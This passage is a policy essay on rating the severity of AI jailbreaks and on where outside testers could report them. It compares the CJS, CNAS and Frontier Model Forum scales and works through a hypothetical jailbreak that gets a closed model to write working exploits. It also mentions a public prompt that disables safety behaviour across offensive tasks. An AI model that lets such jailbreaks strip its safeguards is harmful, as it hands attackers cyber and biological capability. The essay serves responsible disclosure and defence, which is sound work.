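CNAS also proposes four criteria, which it calls axes. *Universality* runs from a single prompt to many prompts in several domains. *Depth* runs from one exchange to a longer conversation to extended work by an agent. *Unlocks* is how dangerous the resulting content is compared with what people can already get. *Diffusion* is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. CNAS doesn't combine these into a single score.

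Suppose two testers spend three weeks attacking a closed model and find a jailbreak that gets it to write working exploits for many flaws of several kinds. Security experts say the results save them days of work compared with any public tool. The jailbreak takes several messages and doesn't work when the model acts as an agent. Anyone with the instructions could get it to work in about four tries, without special skill. The testers have told only the developer.

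| Feature of the finding | CJS | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Saves experts days of work | Capability gain: high | Unlocks: high |
| Works for many flaws, but only in cybersecurity | Breadth: high | Universality: middle |
| Works in a conversation but not with an agent | No criterion | Depth: middle |
| Takes about four tries and no special skill | Ease of weaponization: middle | No criterion |
| Known only to the testers and the developer | Discoverability: zero | Diffusion: lowest |

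The finding would probably rate Medium or High on the CJS scale. Officials using CNAS's axes would see that the jailbreak is dangerous but that hardly anyone has it, and they would have to decide for themselves how strongly to respond.

If somebody posted the jailbreak online before the developer fixed it, its discoverability score would go from zero to the maximum. The finding would then resemble one of Anthropic's own examples, a public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, which Anthropic rates CJS-4 according to Mitchell (2026), *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. CNAS's diffusion rating would also go to its highest level, and CNAS's other ratings would stay the same.

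Two years later, ordinary security tools might write the same exploits. The jailbreak would still be public, easy and broad, but its capability gain would be zero, so its rating would drop to CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before it became public in December 2021 would have helped attackers greatly, but finding it now gives them nothing new.

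Judging a jailbreak by what it adds is sensible, and it would have helped in June. If Anthropic's comparison was right, Amazon's finding would score CJS-0. But under this rule, if GPT-5.5 will do something dangerous, a jailbreak that gets Fable 5 to do the same adds nothing, and the next developer can cite both models as precedent. Every company could honestly report that its jailbreaks were harmless while the models available to attackers kept improving. Graders should keep a record of what the weakest public model will do and publish it with the scores.

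The zero for discoverability is also too low when a trusted tester has kept the technique confidential, because another team may find it next week. The effort the first team needed predicts that risk better than the number of people who know the technique, so the three weeks in the example should count for more than the testers' confidentiality.

*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter *Resilient Cyber*, compares Anthropic's proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. It reports that the US government's cybersecurity agency stopped using CVSS scores to set repair deadlines for federal agencies because the scores don't show whether criminals are exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system matters. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers than in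 a customer-service chatbot. CNAS's depth axis captures part of that difference, but someone still has to check where customers are using the model.

*Resilient Cyber* also objects to developers owning the scale others will use to judge their models. Its author would prefer that an independent body own it, such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit with its own scoring system for AI flaws. He is a founding member of that project, but his objection still holds. To limit the problem if developers keep doing the grading, Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting the tester appeal to an outside expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with approval from its leadership, and each company would publish how often it did so.

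The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, has since released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four criteria very similar to Anthropic's, each scored from 0 to 3. The score for capability gain sets both a maximum and a minimum for the final rating. A jailbreak scores 3 on this criterion if it makes the model about as good at cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards. To score 3 for scope, it must work in at least two unrelated kinds of attack without being redesigned.

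The forum invited comments until December 21 and advised people not to rely on the framework before then. If developers adopt it, they will at least describe the same finding in the same terms. But the companies being graded still control it, and it covers only cyber jailbreaks. For biology, Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest building on existing standards such as BioTIER.

### Who could coordinate the reports

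Even with a common scale, testers need somewhere to send their reports. Several groups have proposed or started clearinghouses, organizations that receive findings and pass them to everyone who needs to act.

CNAS wants the US government to run one through CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA). They would accept reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variations, try them on models from across the industry, score the risk, inform other agencies and authorize publication. They would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead. This process would have helped in the Fable 5 case, because a government team could have tested Amazon's claim before the Commerce Department acted on it.

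Reporting to a government agency would suit some outsiders better than others. A tester in Brazil might not want to send a working attack to an American intelligence agency, which might find it useful. Government control over publication could also become as permanent as a developer's NDA, so the process would need a deadline after which the tester could publish at least a general account.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave prefer an independent organization modeled on the CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports of software flaws. It would check submitters' identities and accept their reports year-round. Outside specialists would help grade the reports on a common scale. The organization would tell all affected developers and relevant governments at the same time, give them a limited time to fix the problem, and then help the tester publish. Developers would pay the bounties. The organization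 would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

Researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities took a first step in July 2026 with FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the CERT center's existing process. Outsiders can use it without waiting for a new institution. But the project is still early, and developers don't have to respond to the reports.

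The Frontier Model Forum has an agreement under which its member companies share information about jailbreaks and defences. A warning can reach several leading developers this way, but an outsider can only report to a member and hope that it passes the report on. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to publish how much they use the agreement.

| | What an outsider could do | What she would still lack |
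|---|---|---|
| CAISI and NSA process (proposed) | Get the government to test and score a finding | Control over when she can publish |
| Independent organization (proposed) | Report once to every affected developer, appear by name and earn a bounty | Any way to force a developer to take part |
| FLARE-AI (running) | Send a report through the CERT center now | A guaranteed answer from the developer |
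| Frontier Model Forum agreement (running) | Nothing directly | A way in |

The independent organization would help outsiders most, because a tester could send one report and get a score from somebody other than the developer. It would also be the most tempting target for thieves, because it might at times hold working jailbreaks for every leading model, and a single leak could expose them all. It could reduce the risk by storing each jailbreak offline, giving each developer only the part that affects its own models, and deleting the full text once every affected developer had tested its fix. For biological jailbreaks, it could keep only the score and leave the harmful answers with the approved testers who graded them.

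Governments and companies could begin with cyber jailbreaks, since they nearly have a common scale for them. A reporting channel for biological jailbreaks is more urgent, because an outsider who finds one and refuses to sign an NDA has nowhere safe to take it. Anthropic and OpenAI could each provide a channel without waiting for a new organization. They could accept reports from anyone, keep the prompts and answers secret, and let the tester announce, after an agreed delay, that the flaw existed and whether the company had fixed it.
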